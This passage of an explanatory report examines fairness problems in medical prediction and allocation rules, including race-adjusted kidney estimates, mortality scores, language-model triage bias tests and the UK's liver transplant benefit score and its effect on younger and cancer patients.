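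The companion study also shows how an audit can miss the problem. Among high-risk patients, staff documented goals of care for 30% of Black patients, 28% of White patients and 24% of others, and the differences were not statistically significant. But 87% of these patients were White, so the similar rates do not establish that the programme treated racial groups alike. An accuracy check can miss the problem too, because it cannot compare predictions with outcomes for patients who never received a prediction.

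The matched comparison has its own weakness, because researchers judge how ill a patient is from the record, and these patients' records were too thin for the model to use. Some may have been more or less ill than they seemed. Even without settling this, a hospital can treat a missing score as a reason for a nurse or doctor to look at the patient, rather than as a low score. That takes staff time, and in Pittsburgh there were almost three patients without a score for every high-risk patient.

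A score can put some patients at a disadvantage even when everyone is scored. In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) tested a model designed to prompt palliative-care consultations on 41,327 patients admitted to three urban hospitals in 2017. The model's accuracy was about five percentage points higher for Black patients than for non-Hispanic white patients. But its false negative rate was also about five points higher for Black patients, so it missed a larger share of those who died within six months.

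A model can be more accurate for one group of patients while missing a larger share of that group's deaths. Suppose 20 of 100 patients in a first group die, and the model flags 25 patients, including 12 of the 20. It has made 21 mistakes, so it is 79% accurate, and it has missed 40% of the deaths. In a second group of 100, ten die, and the model flags eight patients, including five of the ten. It has made only eight mistakes, so it is 92% accurate, but it has missed half the deaths. Accuracy is higher in the second group mainly because more of its members survive and the model flags few patients.

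Teeple and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients who were Hispanic, younger, on Medicaid or without recorded insurance, or living in poorer areas. Standard measures of calibration and of how well the model ranked patients showed no consistent differences between groups. They suspect that age explains part of the pattern, because the model relied heavily on age and Black patients in the sample were younger on average. The model could therefore underestimate the risk of a dying 50-year-old. A hospital could lower the cut-off for younger patients to find more of those who are dying, but it would also refer more who are not, and the palliative team would need room for the extra referrals.

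### A kidney test adjusted for race

In kidney disease, the disadvantage came from an attempt to measure kidney function more accurately. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, the muscle waste product that also goes into MELD. The estimate, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is roughly the number of millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, so a lower number means worse kidney function. Before 2021, US laboratories typically reported one value for Black patients and another for everybody else, as Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, explains in HCPLive's *Rewriting race based eGFR equation changed kidney transplant access*. Earlier studies had found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black, so the equations gave a Black patient a higher eGFR than a non-Black patient of the same age and sex with the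 same blood test result.

That difference affected waiting time on the transplant list. A US patient who has not started dialysis can begin to build up waiting time only when their eGFR falls to 20 or below. If the adjustment raised results by 16%, a white woman with an eGFR of 19 would start building up time at once, while a Black woman with identical blood results would have a reported eGFR of 22 and would have to get sicker first.

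Testing the equation's average accuracy could not settle whether this was fair, because researchers had added race to improve that average. The problem was that the equation applied a group average to each Black patient, regardless of her own body. The extra points that MELD 3.0 gives women are a similar shortcut. But the liver adjustment moves up patients whom the blood test had held back, while the kidney adjustment held back patients from a group with much higher rates of kidney failure. Anyone who accepts one adjustment and rejects the other is probably judging how it affects people as well as how well it fits the data.

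The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which recommended an equation without race, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. The US transplant network banned race-based formulas on 27 July 2022. The ban did not correct late start dates already on record, so on 5 January 2023 the network began to restore lost waiting time, according to a presentation from SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses US transplant data. The hospital must find a past test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then moves the patient's start date back to the date of that test. OPTN (2025) rules require every kidney programme to check all its candidates and to tell them the outcome within ten business days of receiving it.

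One patient, Evans, told Good Morning America that she was shocked to get her letter in 2023. Her waiting time had begun in April 2019, and the new calculation moved the start back to 2015.

The latest national figures come from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026). By June 2025, 21,119 Black patients had moved up the kidney transplant list, Lapid reported for Reuters. The median gain was 1.7 years, according to the American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity by Removing Race* (2026). The study found that the wait time modification policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates, with no significant change for other candidates.

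Garimella is a little too quick to take that last result as evidence that correcting the injustice took nothing from others. A kidney that goes to one patient cannot go to another, so unless the supply grew enough to cover the extra transplants, somebody waited longer. There were few extra transplants and many other candidates, so a small loss for each candidate would be hard to detect. It is not obviously unfair for someone to wait longer because another patient has regained waiting time they should have had all along, but it is still a loss.

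Getting waiting time back also depends on old laboratory records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Of these, 104 (38.1%) lacked the records they needed, and 109 (39.8%) received a correction. Nine had died. The average gain was 2.7 years, and one patient got back 21 years. Patients who received nothing were more likely to have only recent blood tests from regular dialysis. They had presumably seen a kidney specialist late, so missing data also limits this remedy. Nationally, 32% of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, according to an account of Jesse Schold's research by CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus.

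The correction also can't help anybody who never joined the list. In HCPLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates*, Garimella calls that the remaining challenge. Khazanchi and colleagues want further work on longer-term outcomes and on why some centres have used the policy more consistently than others, according to Boston Medical Center. They also warn, in Lapid's report, that recent efforts to stop collecting race and ethnicity in the national kidney data system could erase decades of progress in monitoring. Removing race from the records is different from removing it from the equation, because without those records nobody could have counted those 5.3 extra transplants. Race-based estimates also persist elsewhere in medicine. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations were still urging a nationwide move to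 race-free eGFR for medication decisions.

### When looking sicker counts against a patient

SOFA, the organ-failure score in many states' plans for rationing ventilators, also uses creatinine. The Network for Public Health Law reported that it overestimated Black patients' risk of death, which lowered their priority under plans that favoured patients likely to survive. The race-adjusted eGFR, a kidney test, had the opposite error. It made Black patients look healthier than they were, which lowered their priority on a transplant list that requires patients to be ill enough.

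Creatinine is a plausible cause of the disadvantage, though probably not the only one. SOFA adds points as creatinine rises, and it does not distinguish recent kidney failure from long-standing kidney disease. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, kidney failure appeared in the records of 7% of Black patients and 3% of White patients. A Black patient with pneumonia is therefore more likely to arrive with several points against them. Long-standing kidney disease does make death more likely, so some of those points may be deserved, but any points beyond what the extra risk justifies are unjust.

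A hospital could easily overlook this if it checked SOFA only across all its patients, because errors about a minority have little effect on the total. Comparing predicted and actual deaths within each group would reveal it. Clinicians could then score the change from a patient's usual creatinine, if that value is on record. Tennessee's 2020 settlement made a comparable change to the part of SOFA that depends on speech.

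### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Ventilator rationing plans are also vulnerable to the loop that Prince and colleagues described, in which deaths that result from withholding treatment seem to confirm the prediction. Suppose a model gives each of 100 intensive-care patients an 80% risk of death, although only 60 of them would die with full treatment. Because of this prediction, doctors stop treating half of them, and all 50 die. Among the other 50, who get full treatment, 30 die. The total is 80 deaths, exactly as predicted, so the error doesn't show up in a calibration check, even though 20 of the people who died could have lived. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model will again give such patients an 80% risk.

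The loop can also run the other way, so that later patients lose care because it worked. Suppose a score flags 100 patients at 30% risk, and the extra care they receive cuts the number of deaths from 30 to 20. The score now appears to overestimate risk. A version retrained on these results would give similar patients 20%, and under a 30% cut-off like Pittsburgh's they would no longer get the extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues faced a form of this problem. The hospital they studied offered its programme to people with high scores, so if the programme had quickly improved those people's health, the researchers could not have used their health to test the score. They ran several checks to rule out a large effect.

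For people close to death, it is harder to say what counts as harm. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* cites trials in which encouraging serious-illness conversations led to fewer transfers to intensive care and earlier referrals to hospice. Some patients who have that conversation decide against intensive care and die sooner than they might have otherwise, which can be what they wanted. In a table of deaths, they look the same as patients the hospital gave up on unless someone recorded who made the decision and why.

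A neutral-looking score is most likely to disadvantage patients about whom doctors were already pessimistic, because doctors have less reason to question a score that predicts a poor outcome for them. When doctors treat few such patients, there are also few records that could prove the pessimism wrong. This is the case for patients with Down syndrome who need a new heart, because US children's centres have put so few of them on their transplant waiting lists.

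The loop distorts the data needed to detect it, so a hospital has to plan for it in advance. It can run a new model for some months without showing clinicians the scores, then compare the scores with what happens to patients. It can also record every decision to limit treatment and exclude those patients when it estimates the risk of death with full treatment, although the remaining patients may be a healthier group. A lottery among patients with roughly equal claims to treatment would create two similar groups, one treated and one not, so the hospital could reliably measure how much the treatment achieves.

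### Words in the record

Many hospital records consist of free text, and software that reads them can pick up the attitudes of the people who wrote them. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas tested this for emergency triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, in a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how the team used real records from two academic hospitals, in California and Massachusetts. They paired patients who had seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source language models which patient should come first. Given neutral clinical summaries, all three models chose the patient who got worse far more often than expected by chance.

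Then the researchers added a single detail, such as a history of frequent emergency visits, and asked the models again. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Describing a patient as a frequent visitor had a harmful effect in every model and at both hospitals, turning the model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Adding race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect, so a hospital that tested its software only by changing a patient's race might have found nothing wrong.

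Stigmatising phrases did more damage than neutral ones in every comparison, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret than the others because the paired phrases differ in more than tone. One pair set "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" against "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which are different medical situations that a good doctor would also respond to differently. Another set the neutral "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" against the stigmatising "17 visits in the past 12 months", which is simply a count. The firmer finding is that these details made the models less likely to pick patients who were about to get worse.

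Someone with a serious illness such as advanced heart failure or cancer may come to the emergency department repeatedly because their body is failing, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish them from someone who comes as often with minor complaints.

Nurses make this kind of mistake too. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of more than 5.3 million visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments, where staff used a standard five-level scale. They rated 3.3% of patients as less urgent than they turned out to be. This happened about 19% more often to Black patients than to White patients, and 37% more often to people who had recently been in intensive care. These figures aren't directly comparable with Jarrett's, since his models compared two patients at a time and had no waiting room to manage. But they do mean that keeping software out of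 triage won't necessarily make it fairer.

Jarrett recommends testing every tool against real patients' outcomes before using it, because the size of the bias varied from model to model. Another approach is to remove stigmatising language from the notes. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* explains that terms such as "non-compliant" and "poor historian" persist because clinicians copy old notes into new ones. The study tested how well language models could find such terms. They correctly sorted 69% of emergency clinicians' notes into stigmatising and non-stigmatising, but only 56% of plan-of-care notes, where guessing would get about half right, according to George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* (2026). The models typically mistook neutral accounts of complex illness in long, dense notes for judgements on the patient. Seriously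 ill people tend to have the longest notes, so a filter like this would probably work worst on theirs.

Deleting every suspect detail is also risky. A doctor may need a patient's psychiatric history to know which drugs are dangerous for them, and an emergency team should watch for different problems if a patient has used heroin that day. A hospital could give the triage software only symptoms, vital signs and test results, which were enough for Jarrett's models to beat chance, and keep the full history for the clinician who sees the patient.

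## What happened when the UK allocated livers by predicted benefit?

Since March 2018 the UK has offered many of its donated livers to the patients who would gain the most survival, according to a statistical model's score. A smaller share of patients have died on the waiting list since then, although the score may not be the only cause. Younger adults have ranked low, which a patient group had warned about in 2015.

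### From local lists to a national score

Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the old arrangement in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024). NHS Blood and Transplant offered each liver to a transplant centre based on the donor's zone, and the centre chose among its own patients by estimated need. Centres estimated need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which, like MELD, uses a few blood tests. A very ill patient could therefore miss a liver that went to a less ill patient in another zone.

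In November 2013 a working group began comparing alternative systems for allocating livers. Its task was to recommend the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). These aims can conflict, and a year later the group recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, which takes account of both. When the scheme started, NHS Blood and Transplant expected it to produce more years of life from the same livers and fewer deaths on the list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

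### How the score works

The transplant benefit score is a subtraction:

Transplant benefit = expected years alive out of the next five with this liver − expected years alive out of the next five without a transplant

Each figure comes from a separate statistical model. The model starts from a baseline survival curve, which gives the share of patients still alive at each point in time, and shifts it up or down according to the patient's characteristics. The area under the curve is the expected number of years of life. If 85% of a group are alive after five years and deaths occur at a steady rate, an average of 92.5% are alive over the period, so each member can expect to live about 4.6 of the five years.

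The original score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The policy in force since October 2025 lists 16 and six. Those about the patient include age, the blood tests that go into MELD, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen and, for people with liver cancer, the number and size of their tumours. Those about the donor include age, diabetes and cause of death. Because the score depends partly on the donor, a patient gets a new one for every liver that becomes available.

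The benefit score decides only some offers. When a donor dies by brain-stem criteria, the liver is offered first to "super-urgent" patients, such as those whose liver has suddenly failed, children with a liver cancer called hepatoblastoma, and people who need certain other organs along with a liver. If surgeons can split the liver, a child or small adult may get part of it. The computer then chooses at random between two groups. With 90% probability, it offers the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, ranked by transplant benefit. Otherwise, it offers the liver to patients with "variant syndromes" (less common reasons for needing a transplant), ranked by waiting time. The service set the 10% share to match these patients' share of the list.

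Each offer is for one named patient, and the surgeon has 45 minutes to accept or decline it. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped are about twice as likely to fail, and the scheme does not rank patients for them. These livers go to the local centre, which chooses the recipient.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* covers March 2018 to September 2025. UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in that time, and about 2,400 of the livers, a little over a third, reached their recipients through the list ranked by benefit. Patients near the top of the list aren't guaranteed a transplant, because surgeons often turn down a particular liver. Patients who received any named offers had a median of two, but 69 patients had 11 or more, and one had 34.

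### What the five-year limit does

The scheme's stated aim was to gain years of life, but its score counts only the first five years. According to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, the developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. Invented figures for two patients, aged 30 and 62, show how much the limit matters.

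| Years counted | Age 30: with / without transplant | Gain | Age 62: with / without transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 4.6 / 3.0 | 1.6 | 4.2 / 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Next 10 years | 8.9 / 3.8 | 5.1 | 7.4 / 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Whole lifetime | 35 / 4 | 31 | 14 / 2.5 | 11.5 |

The older patient ranks first on predicted benefit over five years, but the younger one gains almost three times as much over a lifetime. Their gains are nearly equal over ten years, so a moderately longer limit would not have settled which patient should come first.

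The limit also undermines the reason for having two models. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so almost every group of patients can expect to live for around 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. Because the score subtracts each patient's expected survival without a transplant from nearly the same number, it ranks patients mainly by how soon they are likely to die without one. Narayanan and colleagues find this ironic, because the new score was supposed to improve on the old one by adding survival after transplant.

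The patient group that objected in 2015 told the service through official channels that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients stood to gain. It also pointed out that children and small adults had their own priority for small livers, while young adults had to compete directly with everyone else. The cap stayed the same at the launch and when the service revised the score in 2022. Narayanan and colleagues add that the developers' 2024 paper discusses the cap among the score's limitations but does not mention its effect on younger patients.

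### What happened to younger adults

A *Financial Times* investigation made the problem public in November 2023, as Narayanan and colleagues recount. It followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out by accident that a score would decide whether she got a liver. She used a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team to learn how the score treated her age. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist at the University of Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. A 2024 modelling study confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

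Trivedi's claim is about the list ranked by benefit, but patients can also get a liver in other ways. A young adult whose liver fails suddenly may qualify as super-urgent. The scheme has also added a category above the ranked list for acute-on-chronic liver failure, in which someone with long-standing liver disease suddenly develops organ failure. These patients are often young adults, and 70% of them used to die within 28 days, according to the British Liver Trust (2024), a patient charity. Centres registered 96 people in this category between March 2018 and September 2025. But both routes are only for patients who are critically ill. For a young person who is deteriorating slowly, the main alternative to the ranked list is a higher-risk liver that the local centre decides to give them.

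A modelling study can show how a formula treats patients of different ages, but not how long real patients wait. In the monitoring figures, the median age of adults joining the list for a planned transplant stayed between 54 and 56 from 2017 to 2025. The age mix of people who received livers from brain-dead donors changed by more than chance would easily explain. The cause of that change therefore probably acted after patients had joined the list, though the statistical test does not identify which age groups gained.

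The monitoring team also found that the chance of getting a transplant within a year of listing changed significantly over time in every adult age group except patients aged 17 to 24. This is weak evidence that the younger patients' chances stayed the same, because over half of the counts for that group were below five.

### When having cancer seemed to help

The score had another fault, which came more from an error in the predictions than from the five-year limit. In a 2023 analysis in *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues found that the model predicting survival without a transplant gave patients with liver cancer a longer expected survival than otherwise identical patients without cancer. This reduced their predicted benefit from a transplant. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding the months when it was suspended because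 of Covid-19.

Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to how the developers built the score, fitting one set of models to patients with cancer and another to patients without, using different sources of data. The cancer patients in those records may have been younger, or healthier in ways the records did not capture. Each set of weights could look sensible on inspection. The error became apparent only when researchers switched a simulated patient's diagnosis from "no cancer" to "cancer" and the predicted survival rose.

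Defenders of the scheme replied in the same journal. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, they argued that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and that an early transplant can serve them badly because the cancer comes back. The defenders also pointed out that deaths on the waiting list had fallen under the scheme.

The argument about stable livers is a good reason for cancer patients as a group to wait longer than others, but it does not explain the finding that adding a tumour to an otherwise identical patient lengthened the patient's predicted survival without a transplant. Recurrence after surgery belongs in the model that predicts survival with a transplant. The critics noted in the exchange that this model had little effect on the score. If so, recurrence could hardly explain why cancer patients received low scores.

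The service re-estimated the models in October 2022. In May 2023 it made another correction by hand, setting the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the factor was statistically significant. This is a precedent for overruling a statistically supported weight.

The cancer problem took much longer to fix than an ordinary software fault. In September 2019 an untested update altered the number of patients who appeared in the ranking, and the service removed the change after eight days. The wrong number of patients is easy to notice, but a list that ranks cancer patients too low looks normal unless somebody checks which kinds of patient get offers.

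### Fewer deaths and longer waits

The strongest evidence for the scheme comes from the outcomes of everyone who joined the adult list for a planned transplant. The figures below show the percentage of each year's new patients with each outcome a year after joining. The rest left the list for other reasons. "Died" includes patients whom doctors removed because their condition had worsened, some of whom moved to the super-urgent list.

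| Year of joining (March to March) | Transplanted | Died or deteriorated | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 19% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 18% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| *Scheme begins* | | | |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

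Before the scheme, 307 of 2,808 new patients (10.9%) died or deteriorated within a year. Among those who joined the list after it began, up to September 2024, 534 of 6,238 (8.6%) did. With about 950 people joining each year, that is roughly 22 fewer a year. Only 2020/21, when the pandemic closed some centres for months, was worse than the years before the scheme.

The improvement is more impressive because livers became harder to get. The share of new patients who had a transplant within a year fell from 71% in 2016/17 to 61% in 2023/24, yet the share who died or deteriorated also fell, from 11% to 8%. This is what one would expect if the livers were going to the people most likely to die without them. Survival at 90 days and one year after surgery did not change significantly.

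But this before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score. On the day the service began ranking patients by benefit, it also stopped confining most of these livers to local zones. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this change, along with a better estimate of need, accounts for much of the gain. A national list that ranked patients by UKELD might have saved nearly as many lives. Separating these effects would require a trial or a simulation that changes one thing at a time. The score also governed only about a third of transplants.

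The scheme may also have postponed some deaths rather than prevented them. Before it began, 12.9% of patients died or deteriorated within two years of joining the waiting list, compared with 11.1% afterwards, a smaller difference than at one year.

The last column of the table matters most to younger patients. Before 2018, between 14% and 19% of new patients were still on the list a year later. Since 2021, about a quarter have been. Those still waiting are likely to be patients the model predicts will survive the wait, and at any given level of illness these are disproportionately the young. Counting deaths does not measure how a long wait affects them. The algorithm already ranks patients by nearly the same measure, so it will tend to look good if the service judges it by deaths on the list.

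### Why do younger patients rank lower?

A 62-year-old could rank ahead of a 30-year-old for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies: the five-year limit, the models' weighting of age, and a deliberate preference for urgent patients.

Most public criticism has concentrated on the five-year limit. If the two invented patients were equally ill, and each could expect to live 2.0 of the next five years without a transplant, the 30-year-old would gain 2.6 years from a transplant and the 62-year-old would gain 2.2. The younger patient would still come first. The limit shrinks a young patient's lead from decades to a few months, but it cannot put her behind. In the original example, the 30-year-old falls behind only because the model also predicts that she will survive longer than the 62-year-old without a transplant.

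That prediction comes partly from the weight given to age. Younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant, as Narayanan and colleagues accept. But in a model of this type, a characteristic such as age usually multiplies the risk of death by the same factor however ill the patient is. If being 30 instead of 62 halved the risk, and a 62-year-old man were expected to live one year without a transplant, a 30-year-old woman with identical blood tests would be expected to live about 1.8. A transplant would gain him 3.2 years and her 2.8, so he would rank higher. She would rank above him only if he had less than about five months to live without a transplant. If youth reduced the predicted risk by more than half, she would have to be even nearer to death to rank above him, which is similar to what Trivedi described.

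It is hard to know whether the model gives age the right weight, because few patients wait for years without a transplant. Of those who joined the list in 2014/15 and 2015/16, nearly three-quarters had received a liver within two years, and only 5% to 6% were still waiting. A five-year forecast of survival without a transplant therefore relies heavily on assumptions. The data may also be biased, because under the old system doctors gave livers to the patients they judged to be sickest. If they were especially quick to transplant young adults who were deteriorating, the young people left in the records would have been the more robust ones, and youth would look more protective than it is. The service could check this in part by comparing predicted with actual deaths in each age group over the first year or two of waiting.

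Defending the scheme as a way to favour urgency does not fit well with what its designers intended. They added a second model to count life after transplant, and they said they expected more life-years. The five-year limit that made benefit close to urgency came from a shortage of data. If the service had wanted an urgency score, it could have used a far simpler one that patients could work out for themselves. The defence does have some support, because one of the working group's two goals was to have as few deaths on the list as possible, and a defender could say that an older patient is in more danger than a younger one with the same blood results. Putting the sickest first would also be a recognisable ethical position, though Persad and colleagues reject it for permanent shortages.

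The age weight therefore puts younger patients at a disadvantage, and the five-year limit removes what would have offset it. Correcting either would help younger patients, but both corrections have drawbacks. A longer horizon would need forecasts over decades, which are less reliable, and it could rank older patients so low that more of them die waiting. Removing age from the score would be easier to explain. But if the 62-year-old really is in more danger than his blood tests alone suggest, some people like him will die because the score leaves this out. Narayanan and colleagues like this remedy least of the three they discuss, though they think it may be the easiest to defend to non-experts. They would also consider collecting better data, or adjusting the formula until the ages of recipients match what society thinks is fair.

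### What the 2025 review recommended

NHS Blood and Transplant had planned to review the scheme after five years. According to the British Liver Trust, the review was meant to decide whether to keep or change the scheme, and its recommendations would go to the organisation's medical director and senior managers. Patients and charities took part. In April 2025 a group of charities asked, among other things, for independent experts to check the calculation and for the service to publish it. Their joint response appears as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025).

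The service presented its draft recommendations at two online meetings on 23 September 2025. PSC Support's response, *NLOS*, dated 29 September, sets out many of them with page references to the draft. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease typically diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties, so it had a strong interest in the question of age.

The committee recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, which would still allow the calculation to include age in some adjusted form. The draft linked the longer waits of patients with this disease to the score's weighting of age, which supports the view that this weighting causes much of the harm.

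The committee's most far-reaching recommendation is a score based on need. It would start from something like UKELD and add other clinical factors and measures of quality of life, because the committee judged that the risk of death alone does not capture need. This would move the UK away from predicted benefit, the principle on which it built the scheme. The practical change may be smaller than this suggests, because the existing score already ranks patients mainly by need. Including quality of life is a bigger change. A person with constant itching, exhaustion or repeated infections can be in great need but have a low risk of dying this year, and neither the old score nor the current one accounts for that. The committee acknowledged that few validated tools exist for measuring quality of life in this setting. Symptom scores will also raise the concern about subjective judgement that kept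 two signs of liver disease out of MELD 3.0.

A need-based score would only partly help younger patients. If it left out age, the two invented patients with identical blood results would tie, and the 30-year-old would no longer lose for being young. But she would get no extra priority for the decades of life ahead of her, as some argue she should.

Other recommendations deal with patients whom the formula fits badly. The committee wanted to rank patients with cancer and the variant syndromes alongside everyone else, adding standard extra points for certain diagnoses. American patients with liver cancer already get something similar, called exception scores. The draft would replace the lottery between two lists with a judgement about how many points each diagnosis is worth. That judgement is easier to debate than a 10% share based on past numbers, but each group will have a reason to lobby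 for more points.

The committee also recommended providing a public calculator for priority scores and introducing appeals immediately. Doctors could already ask a national panel to let a patient join the list in exceptional circumstances, but nobody could challenge a patient's place in the ranking, and doctors could not override it. PSC Support argues that the calculator has to come first, because patients need to see their scores before they can contest them.

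PSC Support also wanted local centres to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped until the new system had been shown to work. Some of its members had received a liver only because a local doctor could choose them. In effect, the group was defending a less transparent method of allocation because it had corrected for the faults of a more transparent one, which is reasonable while those faults remain.

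The committee finished its work by the end of 2025. In November, statisticians were still examining the likely effects of its recommendations, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). NHS Blood and Transplant announced in its *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was moving into an implementation phase led by Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford, its head of transplant statistics. The allocation policy that took effect in October still ranked patients by transplant benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant counted 781 people on the UK liver list in March 2025, and changing the score would reorder most of them.

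It is unclear how quickly that will happen. PSC Support complained that adjustments agreed earlier had not been made for more than five years, and it asked for suitable computer systems so that the next set would not be similarly delayed. The service could start an appeals process while it is still testing the replacement model, because appeals don't require a new model.

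## What do patients waiting for an organ say is unfair?

Patients have three main objections to the rules that rank them. Some say a rule counts the wrong thing, some say they cannot find out how it works, and some say nobody has the power to reconsider the result. These complaints are only partly about computation, since patients can make them about a rule that a clerk could apply from a printed list.

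Until December 2026, the UK heart service placed children behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. The rule used no statistical model, yet urgently ill children waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). After pressure from families and children's heart specialists, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that urgently ill children would go ahead of adults for suitable adult hearts. It expected the number of children's heart transplants to rise by a third.

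### Whose views are on record

Most of what UK liver patients have said has reached the public through charities and journalists. Seven patient organisations sent the 2025 review of the liver scheme a joint response, dated 14 April, which PSC Support published. Patients and members of the public could sign it for one week, and 103 did, 29 of them anonymously. Signatories did not have to be on the waiting list, so the count is weak evidence of how widely patients share these views. Three of the organisations each represent people with a single immune-related liver disease. None of the seven is specifically for older patients or people with alcohol-related disease, who might lose priority under some of the proposed changes.

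The response includes short accounts by four people, all of whom received a liver, so these accounts don't show whether patients who died waiting thought the ranking was fair. South Hams Today, a local news site in Devon, reported that 69 people died waiting for a liver in 2022.

Researchers have questioned kidney patients more systematically, though in small numbers and some years ago. *Patient preferences, knowledge and beliefs about kidney allocation* (Gibbons, Cinnirella and colleagues, 2017) reports telephone interviews with 36 UK patients between December 2013 and August 2014. Twelve were waiting for a kidney, 20 had received one from a living or dead donor, and four had received one that failed. The interviews were part of the national ATTOM research programme, lasted 52 minutes on average, and covered the UK's points-based kidney allocation scheme.

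For *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation* (2012), Tong, Jan and colleagues brought together 37 patients from two Australian hospitals in March 2011, 24 with a transplant and 13 on dialysis. The patients met in six groups for two hours to discuss what should decide who gets a kidney, and then each ranked the factors privately.

Both kidney studies included only English speakers, and the UK study did not recruit patients doctors had judged unsuitable for a transplant. Some of the Australian dialysis patients missed the meetings because they were too sick or tired, or had a dialysis session at the same time. The patients with the most at stake were therefore probably the least likely to take part.

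### Complaints that the rule counts the wrong thing

The seven liver organisations' main objection to the UK scheme, which ranks patients by predicted benefit, is that its score leaves out patients' poor quality of life while they wait. They accept that fewer people have died on the list since the scheme began, and that it never aimed to equalise waiting times.

One of the four patients waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to work, with no income or state benefits. Another, who was 41 at transplant, had attacks of cholangitis, an inflammation of the bile ducts, at least twice a week. A third, who was 46 at transplant, had such severe itching that sleep was almost impossible. The youngest, who was 27 at transplant, said they had made a suicide plan after a couple of years on the list.

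The organisations chose these accounts to make a case, and four accounts cannot show how common such suffering is. But all four people survived and got a liver, so they count as successes in figures that track only deaths and transplants. Their accounts are good evidence that those figures leave out suffering like theirs.

Three years before the scheme began, Martine Walmsley of PSC Support pointed out in *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* (2015) that it would treat suffering inconsistently. Patients with "variant syndromes", some of whom qualify for a transplant only because their quality of life is so poor, would move up their own list as they waited. Someone with an equally poor quality of life and a mildly failing liver would move up the main list only by getting sicker. This objection does not depend on a computer calculating the score, since a doctor who always chose the patient nearest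 to death would also give no credit for years of itching or exhaustion.

The charity's objections to how the score handles age are more closely tied to the calculation. Walmsley, who warned about the five-year limit on counted survival, also noted that the planners' own modelling predicted that fewer young people, cancer patients and people with primary sclerosing cholangitis would get a liver within a year of joining the list. The planners could not estimate an average wait for people with that disease, and could say only that the median was "over 305" days. She still agreed that predicted benefit was the best principle available, but asked for at least three scheduled points in the first five years at which the service could modify the scheme, with patients involved.

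Before the score, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days for a liver, about 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to BBC News' 2023 report *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. By 2023 the averages were 204 days for the younger group and 48 for the older one, according to South Hams Today, a gap of 156 days. On these figures, the younger patients' wait had grown by about a month and the older patients' wait had fallen by nearly three, so the gap widened mostly because older people were getting livers sooner, which was partly the aim of the scheme. If the averages cover only people who received a liver, though, they leave out everyone who waited for years without one.

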